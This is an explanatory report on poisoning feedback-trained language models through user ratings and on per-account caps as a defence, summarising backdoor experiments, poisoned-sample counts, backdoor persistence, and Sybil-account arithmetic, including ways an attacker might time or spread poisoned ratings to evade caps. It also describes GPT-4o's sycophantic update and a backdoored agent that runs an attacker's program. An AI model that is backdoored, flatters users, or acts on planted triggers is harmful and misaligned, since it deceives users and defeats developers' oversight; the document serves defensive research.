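# Limits on each user's influence as a defence against small-scale poisoning of feedback-trained models

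## How does user feedback train a model, and why limit each user's share?

Chatbot users give feedback by rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. Companies train later versions of the model on some of this feedback. A contribution bound is any rule that limits how much one account can affect the trained model, where an account is the identity to which the platform attributes feedback. The main weakness of every such rule is that one person may hold several accounts.

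One reason to limit each user's influence is that anybody can open an account, and their ratings may become training data. Most people rate honestly, but a few may use their ratings to teach the model something false or harmful, which researchers call poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have widely regarded this risk as low, partly because they expected the many honest ratings to dilute any one person's bad ones. But experiments since 2025 suggest that a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough, however large the dataset is.

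### From a thumbs-up to a training record

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. They then train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Ratings are usually used after that, in preference learning, which trains the model to produce answers that people rated higher and avoid those they rated lower.

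When a user clicks the thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, the click alone gives the company very little information, so the company also keeps the text around it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may train on the entire conversation once a user rates a response, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole related conversation for up to five years after a rating and may train models on it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*

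The record of that click contains the prompt, the answer, the rating and the account. A training algorithm needs only the first three. Hillel and colleagues write their dataset as a list of triples (x, y, f), for prompt, answer and feedback, which leaves out who gave the feedback. This omission matters only when a developer wants to limit each person's share, because the developer must then know, at some point before or during training, which records came from the same account. Anthropic sensibly protects privacy by de-linking feedback from the user's ID before using it, and for its commercial products it removes the link to the customer's ID too. It does not state whether an anonymous label still ties one person's ratings together afterwards. If none does, any limit per account has to be applied before the de-linking.

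Some feedback involves no click. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to it while they work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction with the current version, turns users' responses into reward signals, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, which leaves little time for anyone to check the feedback by hand.

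### Reward models, DPO and KTO

The record then has to become a change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The older route goes through a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how much people would like that answer. In the standard version, people compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and developers fit the scores so that the gap between them predicts the choice:

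P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developer then runs reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started.

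Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model by showing how to compute the score from the language model itself. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. Their method, DPO, trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The adjustment is strongest when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order.

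KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single ratings, such as a thumbs-up, rather than pairs of answers. It compares an answer's score with a baseline drawn from the model's own range of answers, then pushes liked answers above the baseline and disliked ones below it. Single ratings are more plentiful than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. On models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO, even when they made KTO's data by splitting each DPO pair into two ratings.

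These calculations ignore who submitted each rating. A user who submits two hundred ratings therefore has very roughly two hundred times the influence of a user who submits one, unless the developer corrects for this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public example of ratings affecting a deployed model involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April, which took around 24 hours.

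OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had introduced "an additional reward signal based on user feedback", which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which had probably amplified the shift.

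The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were therefore one suspected cause among several. OpenAI published no experiment that separates these causes, and it did not disclose how much weight the new signal carried. Ratings also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, and the aggregate results, which included thumbs ratings, were good. The company gave these results more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, who thought the model felt slightly off.

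A limit on each account's influence would probably have changed little here, because the most likely source of the tilt is a mild preference for agreement shared by very many users. The episode matters for poisoning because it confirms that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have been used to train a product on that scale, which outside researchers would otherwise have to assume.

How much of that data came from any one account is unknown. No developer appears to have published a limit on the feedback it uses from each user. There was none in OpenAI's or Anthropic's help pages in August 2026, or in Cursor's description of its training cycle. Even open models lack this kind of detail. According to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, none as of 2026 has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers may well apply limits in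 private, and they would have a reason to keep them secret, since an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just under it.

### The attacker and the vocabulary of poisoning

The attacker is an ordinary customer with one or more normal accounts, who writes whatever prompts he likes and rates the answers as he pleases. He cannot write the answers himself, alter stored records, see the model's parameters or interfere with the training pipeline in any other way. Hillel and colleagues call such a person unprivileged. Because he can reinforce only what the model has produced, he must first get it to give the answer he wants at least some of the time. Much earlier work on poisoned preference data assumed a stronger attacker who controls both the prompt and the answer, so its results probably overstate what an ordinary user can do.

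Hillel and colleagues tested the weaker attacker with simulated logs and small open models of about 7 billion parameters. Prompts and ratings were enough to plant false claims and a preference for insecure code. They did not attack a live product, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate.

A poisoned sample is a training example, here usually a rated answer, supplied to make the model misbehave. An attacker's poisoning budget is the number of poisoned samples, or of accounts, that he controls. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the basic method with an example from preference training. If an attacker relabels a request for bomb-making instructions from harmful to harmless, the model may learn to comply. The review also covers 2023 experiments on chatbots that learn from their own conversations.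 Researchers talked to the chatbots abusively, and after the next update the chatbots produced abuse, to a degree the researchers could control.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase that no ordinary user would type, appears in the input. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a developer who does not know it can test the model at length and find nothing wrong. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Hillel and colleagues wanted the model to give a false answer to a plain question, whoever asked it.

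Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. The figure is of little use without the form of the question and the rate before the attack, because both affect it heavily. In one experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 records, 200 of them poisoned, to make it believe in a fictional animal. When they made it choose between a true and a false statement, it picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. When they asked what the animal was, 200 poisoned records were too few, and the model went back to its original answer. On questions about financial news, the same kind of model agreed with the false claim 34% of the time before any poisoning.

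Sybil accounts are many accounts that one person or group secretly runs. They may be fake, hijacked or bought from a reseller.

### Three kinds of limit

Spam filter operators faced this problem years before chatbot operators did. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by Google's anti-abuse research lead, describes spammers who reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" so that Gmail's filter would learn to let it through. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Part of his advice was to prevent a small group of users from accounting for a large fraction of the training data, either by limiting how many examples each user may contribute or by giving a user's reports less weight as their number grows. He also noted that people respond to limits on what one account may do by getting more accounts, and called the widespread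 use of such limits a major driver of the black market in accounts and IP addresses.

Developers can limit each user's influence on a feedback-trained model in three ways, which can be combined. A per-user cap limits how many of an account's feedback items go into training. Clipping scales down an account's gradient or update (the change to the parameters computed from its data) when its length exceeds a fixed limit. Noise is random variation that the developer adds during training, large enough to hide any single account's contribution.

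Researchers developed this combination largely to protect privacy. A model that depends heavily on one person's data may reveal something about that person, so they wanted training to produce nearly the same model whether or not that person took part. User-level differential privacy guarantees this mathematically, and a number called epsilon measures the strength of the guarantee. The same guarantee limits poisoning, because it keeps any single user from changing the model much.

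That reasoning covers a single user. A patient attacker with many Sybil accounts (fake accounts run by one person) looks to the platform like many users, each well within the rules, and may need only a few hundred poisoned samples in total. The question is whether limits on each account can still stop the attack, or at least make it expensive, without lowering model quality more than honest users would accept.

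## How many poisoned samples does it take to implant a behaviour?

Most of the evidence that a few hundred poisoned samples can be enough comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work on pretraining had described the amount an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If attackers do need a percentage, larger datasets are harder to poison. At 0.1%, a dataset of 260 billion tokens would require 260 million poisoned ones, more than most attackers could write and publish. Feedback would work the same way, because every new honest user would make the attacker's job harder. But if attackers need only a fixed number of samples, adding more data or users doesn't protect the developer in this way.

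### Models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest dataset was more than 20 times the size of the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which changed how diluted the poison was without changing the model's size. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

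The behaviour was deliberately simple. The model should write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. They tested no number in between, so the threshold for this behaviour lies somewhere from 100 to 250.

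The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The result stayed much the same even though the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of every size, after each had processed about the same number of poisoned documents.

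Gibberish is easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than the rate.

The number of poisoned samples needed did depend on how they were spread across batches, the groups of training data after which a model updates its parameters. When many poisoned samples shared a batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model has to make a certain number of updates that contain some poison. In a separate test where poison filled whole batches, implanting the backdoor took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 samples. The figure of 250 is therefore a result for one behaviour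 and one arrangement of the data. Shuffled feedback would scatter an attacker's ratings across many batches, which is the arrangement in which the attack needed fewer samples.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

Feedback is applied to a model that has already been pretrained, so fine-tuning is a closer comparison than pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. For each poisoned sample, they added one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

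The number of poisoned samples again determined the outcome, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The paper gives exact scores for one model, trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all those without it. When the trigger was similar but incorrect, the model behaved normally 93% of the time.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to make the model switch into German on more than 80% of triggered inputs, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The harmful-request backdoor took more samples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama. The researchers could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

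Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to these results. For the German backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo the formula was:

success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned samples. With no poison the exponent is 1, and the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each extra poisoned sample multiplies the exponent by 0.9, so the success rate climbs towards 100%. The number of poisoned samples needed for a given success rate therefore grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. By this formula, reaching 80% success takes about a sixth more poisoned samples with a dataset of 100,000 than with one of 1,000. With a billion samples, far more than were tested, it would take about a third more than with 1,000.

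The formula is useful only for showing the general form of the relationship. With its rounded constants, it gives fewer poisoned samples than the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

The developer's settings affected the number of poisoned samples needed much more than the size of the dataset did. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. With a dataset of 1,000 samples, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A developer could make poisoning harder this way, though the model would presumably also learn less from honest samples.

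Poisoned samples worked best when they were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they came at the start, their effect mostly wore off because clean samples followed. When they came at the end, 100 or more worked well if the learning rate stayed constant, but the attack failed if the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training schedules.

### Ratings from ordinary users

In all these experiments, the attacker writes the training text. Hillel and colleagues measured how much harder it is to implant a behaviour as an ordinary user, who can only rate what the model writes.

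With suitable prompts, GPT-5 gave the unwanted answer in 43% of attempts, and the two small open models tested, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it in 47% and 68%. An attacker would therefore need only about two attempts, on average, to get each answer he wanted to upvote.

Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, as a privileged attacker could. With 200 poisoned records out of 2,000, the model chose the false claim in 97% of two-option questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. The same number of records from an ordinary user had much less effect, as the table shows. The table includes the rate before the attack where Hillel and colleagues report one.

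| What the attacker wanted | Training method | Poisoned records | Honest records | Two-option test | Open-ended test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a fictional animal | KTO | 200 | 1,800 | 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| Belief in a fictional animal | DPO | 200 | 1,800 | 11% | 5% |
| False financial news | KTO | 200 | 1,800 | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | KTO | 100 | 10,000 | 73% (34% before) | Not given |
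| Insecure code | KTO | 200 | 1,800 | 53% | 60% |
| False claims, type not stated | KTO | 5,000 | 5,000 | Not given | 16% |

The row with 10,000 honest records is the main evidence that the fixed-number pattern extends to ratings. Hillel and colleagues found a statistically significant effect from 100 poisoned records, and adding honest ones did little to weaken it. But the test was a choice between two statements. The rise from 34% to 73% is a real change in the model, but a weaker effect than making a chatbot volunteer false news.

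The insecure code is more worrying, because it appeared when the model wrote code freely. The flaw was a single setting that switches off a security check on web connections, and the model already knew how to write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to replace what it knows with a new claim. Ordinary capability tests would not have caught any of these attacks, since scores on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed.

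False claims were much harder to implant in open-ended answers. The model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 records were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues take this as a sign that enough poisoned records would eventually succeed. They may be right, but half the dataset was poisoned in that run, so the effect could be due to either the number of poisoned records or their proportion. An attacker is also unlikely to supply half of a large company's feedback.

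The results for DPO were weak as well. Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable to those for KTO, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 65%. Their wording also doesn't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model's rate.

### Poisoned comparisons

Other researchers have found DPO much easier to poison when the attacker is stronger and has a different goal. This work goes back to *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), in which the attacker is a paid annotator who writes prompts, compares two answers from the model and says which is less harmful. A chatbot user does something similar when the product shows two answers side by side. The annotator adds a trigger to his prompts and always picks the more harmful answer, so that anyone who later types the trigger can get harmful answers on any topic.

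Rando and Tramèr simulated poisoning by altering some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in Anthropic's public preference data, then training Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the result. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of cases on triggered prompts. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, that fell to 42.5%, so it usually favoured the harmful answer.

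The language model trained against that reward model was much more resistant. The backdoor reached it only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, though 3% (about 1,300) was enough if the poison covered a single topic or if reinforcement learning ran through the data twice.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the rate of poisoning matters more than the number of poisoned samples, because the run with two passes produced a weaker backdoor than the run at 5%. The evidence for this conclusion, which appears to contradict Souly and colleagues, is thin. A second pass only repeats the same samples, and the dataset stayed the same size throughout, so the rate and the number always rose together. The results show that this attack needed more than a thousand comparisons, but not what would happen with ten times as much honest data.

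Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data with newer models in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Their backdoor also made the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. When they poisoned only the DPO stage of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. If they used every comparison in that part of Anthropic's dataset, 1.5% and 2% correspond to about 640 and 850 poisoned comparisons.

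Poisoning only the reward model had almost no effect, even at a 5% poisoning rate. The attack worked better for Rando and Tramèr, possibly because they also included the poisoned data in the supervised fine-tuning that came first, which they did for simplicity. They state that the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues found that it succeeded only when they poisoned both stages. Either way, a developer who trains a separate reward model seems better protected than one who applies DPO directly to comparisons.

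These DPO results are harder to reconcile with the weak ones from Hillel and colleagues. The number of poisoned samples may explain part of the difference, since 10% of 2,000 records is only 200, fewer than the 640 or so that Sanderson and colleagues probably used. The attacks also had different goals. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can usually still answer them, so the attacker only has to remove the refusals, while a belief in a fictional animal has to be taught.

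An experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives some support to this second explanation. The researchers ran DPO with 10% of the comparisons poisoned so that the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI. The trained models favoured the poisoned answer on nearly all of the training pairs but expressed the view much less reliably in reply to new prompts, so a model can learn to rank one answer above another without becoming likely to write it.

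### Whether the behaviour lasts

Companies usually keep training a model on new data, so a backdoor has to survive later training. Several results suggest that clean training gradually weakens backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, more pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the backdoor's success rate. When they placed all the poisoned samples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean samples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

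Training on the opposite behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This case favours the developer because the clean examples were chosen with the backdoor in mind. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their 250-document backdoors would survive the full process that turns a pretrained model into a product.

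Sanderson and colleagues found that a backdoor can be recovered after later training appears to have removed it. When they poisoned 2% of the refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning, or about 90 examples, the backdoor's success rate was above 90%. Clean DPO, or clean reinforcement learning against a reward model, then reduced the rate almost to zero. But the backdoor returned when the later stage also contained some poison. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and then 1% of the DPO comparisons gave a 100% success rate, while poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples and then running clean DPO gave 0%.

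For models trained on feedback, this is a reason not to rely on the next round of training to remove the poisoning. A company that keeps collecting ratings also lets the attacker keep supplying them. Cursor's five-hour training cycle would give an attacker several chances a day, although nobody has shown an attack of this kind against Cursor.

A backdoor can also survive later training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned. They then trained the models as agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor still made the agent download and run a program from the attacker.

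The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally, the largest model scored 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the final score was 10.5%.

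The content of the clean data probably explains much of the difference between these studies. Sanderson and colleagues' clean comparisons taught the model to avoid harmful answers, which the backdoor was meant to elicit. Souly and colleagues' alignment data likewise countered their German backdoor. Hu and colleagues' clean data taught the agent to follow instructions and use tools, and nothing in it contradicted the link between the trigger and the command. A developer is therefore better protected against a backdoor that breaks a rule it already trains for, such as refusing dangerous requests, than against a false claim about an obscure subject, which the clean data may never correct.

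### When a number is enough

The evidence for a fixed number is strongest for narrow behaviours with a trigger. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 20 in pretraining and 100 in fine-tuning, and the number of poisoned samples needed for these behaviours barely changed. A trigger helps because honest data almost never contains it, so honest examples do not contradict the poisoned ones. The model can learn to refuse harmful requests from thousands of honest examples and to comply after the trigger from a hundred poisoned ones.

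An attacker who wants the model to give a false answer to anyone who asks has no trigger to separate the poisoned ratings from honest ones. Hillel and colleagues found that honest ratings did little to weaken such an attack, but they suggest this was because the ratings came from a general dataset unrelated to the false claims. The result might have been different if many honest users had asked the same question and marked the false answer down.

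That suggests the proportion of poisoned ratings could matter after all, if it is measured among ratings on the attacked subject rather than across the whole dataset. None of these experiments varied that proportion, so this remains a guess. If it is right, popular subjects are fairly safe, and the exposed subjects are those few honest users ask about, such as a small company, a little-known person or a rarely used piece of software.

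These experiments don't show that a few hundred ratings could produce a broad change of character, such as the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

Complicated behaviours also seem to require more poisoned samples. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the largest model produced the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That result came from a single run with the weaker, rare-string trigger. A run with about 50,000 documents scored only 0.8%, so these low figures are mostly noise. Still, they show that 250 documents cannot be assumed to be enough for every backdoor.

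Nobody has tested the pattern on models as large as those companies now sell. Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments went up to 13 billion parameters, and the experiments on ratings and comparisons used models no larger than that. Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' work, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, though all three models trained on the same amount of text. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

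The experiments also differ from deployed chatbots in the amount of feedback. Hillel and colleagues' largest dilution test on ratings had 10,000 honest records, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users presumably collects very quickly.

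## What does a cap on each account's feedback cost the attacker, and what does it cost honest users?

Under a per-user cap, the simplest contribution bound, the developer trains on at most c feedback items from each account. An attacker who needs more than c poisoned samples therefore has to use more than one account. The backdoor experiments suggest that the number of samples needed hardly changes with the size of the dataset. If so, the number of accounts needed for a given c hardly changes either. The cap also discards honest feedback, mostly from the people who give the most.

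### How a cap works

The developer counts each account's feedback records. If an account has c records or fewer, the developer keeps them all. For every other account, the developer has to choose which c records to keep.

Choosing at random which records to keep is the hardest method to exploit. Suppose an attacker mixes 10 poisoned ratings with 90 harmless ones so that his account looks normal. At c = 10, a random choice keeps one poisoned rating on average, so the disguise reduces his effect by nine-tenths. Keeping the most recent records gives the developer fresher data, but an attacker who knows roughly when collection ends can submit his harmless ratings first and his ten poisoned ones last.

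A developer can also limit how many records each account contributes on one topic, for example by keeping ten records per account but no more than two on any subject. An attacker who wants the model to repeat a false claim about a small company then gets only two useful ratings from each account, and needs five times as many accounts. The topic limit does little against a backdoor with a trigger, because the attacker can attach the trigger to questions on any subject. It also restricts honest specialists, so a nurse who rates only answers about medicines would have just two ratings kept.

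The developer can reduce the weight of records instead of discarding any. With a cap of c, each record from an account with m records gets a weight of 1 or c/m, whichever is smaller. At c = 10, each record from an account with 200 counts as one-twentieth, and the account's total weight is 10. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) applies an equivalent rule to counts, shrinking each user's tallies in proportion until their total is no more than the limit.

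Weighting lets the model learn from all 200 of a keen user's prompts, which is useful if the prompts are varied. But it may also help the attacker, who could supply 250 different poisoned samples from one account, each at 4% strength. These would reach many more of the model's updates than ten full-strength samples could. Souly and colleagues found that poison works with fewer samples when it is spread over many updates, but they counted whole samples, so their results don't show whether 250 samples at 4% strength do more than ten at full strength. Until somebody tests this, discarding records is the safer choice.

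The developer also has to decide what counts as one item. One rating can bring a whole conversation into training, so ten ratings could mean ten short exchanges or ten very long ones. Capping rated answers or words of text limits this variation more than capping clicks.

All these versions depend on knowing which records came from the same account. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, point out that this conflicts with the privacy principle of keeping as little personal information as possible, because a company has to hold identifiers that it could otherwise delete. Even then, an identifier such as a browser cookie does not reliably identify one person. People who worry about privacy often change their identifiers frequently, which makes one person look like several, and an attacker with Sybil accounts creates the same effect deliberately.

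### The number of accounts an attacker needs

If an attacker needs N poisoned samples and each account can supply c, he needs

accounts = N / c, rounded up

For N = 250, the number of poisoned documents that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the attacker needs one account if there is no cap, 25 accounts at c = 10, and 250 at c = 1. His total cost for accounts is this number multiplied by the price of one account. The number of honest users isn't in the formula, so services with ten thousand and a hundred million users are equally exposed if their caps are the same.

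Other attacks need different values of N, but the number of accounts required is still N/c. Hillel and colleagues found a measurable effect on the model's beliefs from 100 poisoned ratings, which would take 10 accounts at c = 10. Rando and Tramèr's main attack used about 2,100 poisoned comparisons, which would take about 210 accounts.

A cap can't go below one item per account, so a cap alone can never force an attacker who needs N poisoned samples to open more than N accounts. A developer can go further by training on only a random part of the feedback the cap lets through. If the cap is 10 and the developer then picks one item in 20, each account gets half a poisoned sample into training on average, and an attacker who needs 250 samples must open about 500 accounts rather than 25.

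The order of these two steps matters. If the developer picks one item in 20 first and then applies the cap, an attacker can submit 200 ratings from each account, of which about ten will be picked and fall within the cap. He then needs roughly 25 accounts again.

Large companies probably collect more ratings than they need, so they may lose little by capping each account's ratings and then sampling from those that remain. This would also make them somewhat harder to attack as they gain users. If the training set stays the same size, each rating becomes less likely to be selected, and the attacker has to submit more. The benefit disappears if the company uses its extra ratings to build a larger training set.

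### Caps per day, per training run and for life

A cap needs a time period as well as a number. If the cap resets each month, an attacker can reuse the same accounts. Over T periods, each account can supply up to c × T samples, so the attacker needs N / (c × T) accounts, rounded up, to supply N samples. Five accounts can supply 250 samples in five months under a monthly cap of 10, while a single account can supply that many in 25 days under a daily cap of 10.

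The effect of a cap per training run depends on which data the run uses. Some developers may train each new model on their whole archive of ratings. A cap on the archive then limits each account to c items in that model, however long it has been active. Other developers continue from the previous model and use only new ratings, so every run gives the attacker a new allowance. If Cursor allowed each account 10 items per five-hour cycle, one account could supply 250 items in just over five days.

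Waiting probably weakens the attack, because the first samples may have lost much of their effect by the time the attacker submits the last, although Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that a little fresh poison can restore it. It is not known how slowly an attacker can add poison before the model forgets it faster than he adds it, and the effectiveness of a monthly cap depends on that rate.

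Daily caps can help keep users' data private, but they would do little against an attacker who is prepared to return the next day. In *Click Without Compromise*, Xiao, Du and colleagues (2024) designed a daily cap for advertising statistics that a company releases every day. Their algorithm limits each user's daily contribution based on a quantile of users' activity, which it estimates without revealing any one user's data. This keeps each day's figures private and fairly accurate. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii make a similar criticism of privacy guarantees that cover only a single day of a user's data, since limiting the guarantee to one day does not change what happens to the person over a longer period.

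A lifetime cap removes the advantage of waiting, but it also excludes later feedback from long-term users. Under a cap of ten ratings, someone who rated ten answers in his first week would have no influence afterwards, although his later ratings would be more useful because they would be about newer models. A lifetime cap also requires a permanent record for each account, though this could be just a running count. A company that removes user IDs from feedback, as Anthropic does, could check and update the count before removing the ID.

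### The feedback that honest users lose

How much a cap hurts honest users depends on how unevenly they give feedback. In a hypothetical service with a million users who rate answers, 900,000 rate one answer each, 90,000 rate ten, and 10,000 rate 200. The 1% of users who rate most produce 53% of the 3.8 million ratings.

| Cap per account | Accounts needed for 250 poisoned samples | Honest ratings kept | Share of honest ratings kept | Heaviest users' share of what is kept |
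|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,800,000 | 100% | 53% |
| 100 | 3 | 2,800,000 | 74% | 36% |
| 50 | 5 | 2,300,000 | 61% | 22% |
| 10 | 25 | 1,900,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 84 | 1,200,000 | 32% | 3% |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000,000 | 26% | 1% |

For this service, loose caps discard many ratings but do little to hinder the attacker. A cap of 50 discards 39% of the ratings, and the attacker needs only five accounts to get around it. Tightening the cap from 10 to 1 discards another 24% of the original ratings but raises the number of accounts needed from 25 to 250. Tight caps work better because most users give only one rating, which no cap discards, while the number of accounts the attacker needs rises faster and faster as the cap approaches one.

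A cap of 10 ratings per account removes nothing from 99% of users. The other 1%, the 10,000 heaviest users, lose 95% of their ratings. A cap of 1 also removes 90% of the ratings given by the 90,000 moderately active users.

The invented figures are similar to those of at least one real service. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) used records from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The records contained 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 per user, compared with 3.8 in the example. A cap of one vote per user would have kept 29% of the votes.

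A cap probably discards a smaller share of the information than of the ratings, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, if any two ratings from the same person have a correlation of ρ, then m ratings give about as much information about average opinion as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, someone's 200 ratings are equivalent to about 9.6 independent ratings, and ten of them to about 5.3. A cap of 10 therefore discards 95% of that person's ratings but less than half of their information about average opinion.

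Training a language model involves more than measuring average opinion, though. The discarded records also contain prompts, and heavy users may ask about things that few others do. A programmer who uses the product all day could supply most of the feedback on some obscure library. Such subjects may already be the easiest to poison, and a cap could make them slightly easier to poison by removing honest feedback.

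Capping also changes whose preferences the model learns. Suppose 80% of the heaviest users' ratings favour short answers, but only 40% of everybody else's do. Without a cap, 61% of all ratings favour short answers, and training would push the model towards them. With a cap of 10, the figure falls to 42%, close to the 40% from counting each person once, and training would push the model away from them. A company that wants to please the typical user should prefer the capped result even if it isn't worried about poisoning, though a company that earns most of its money from its heaviest users may not.

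### Why the most accurate cap may be a weak defence

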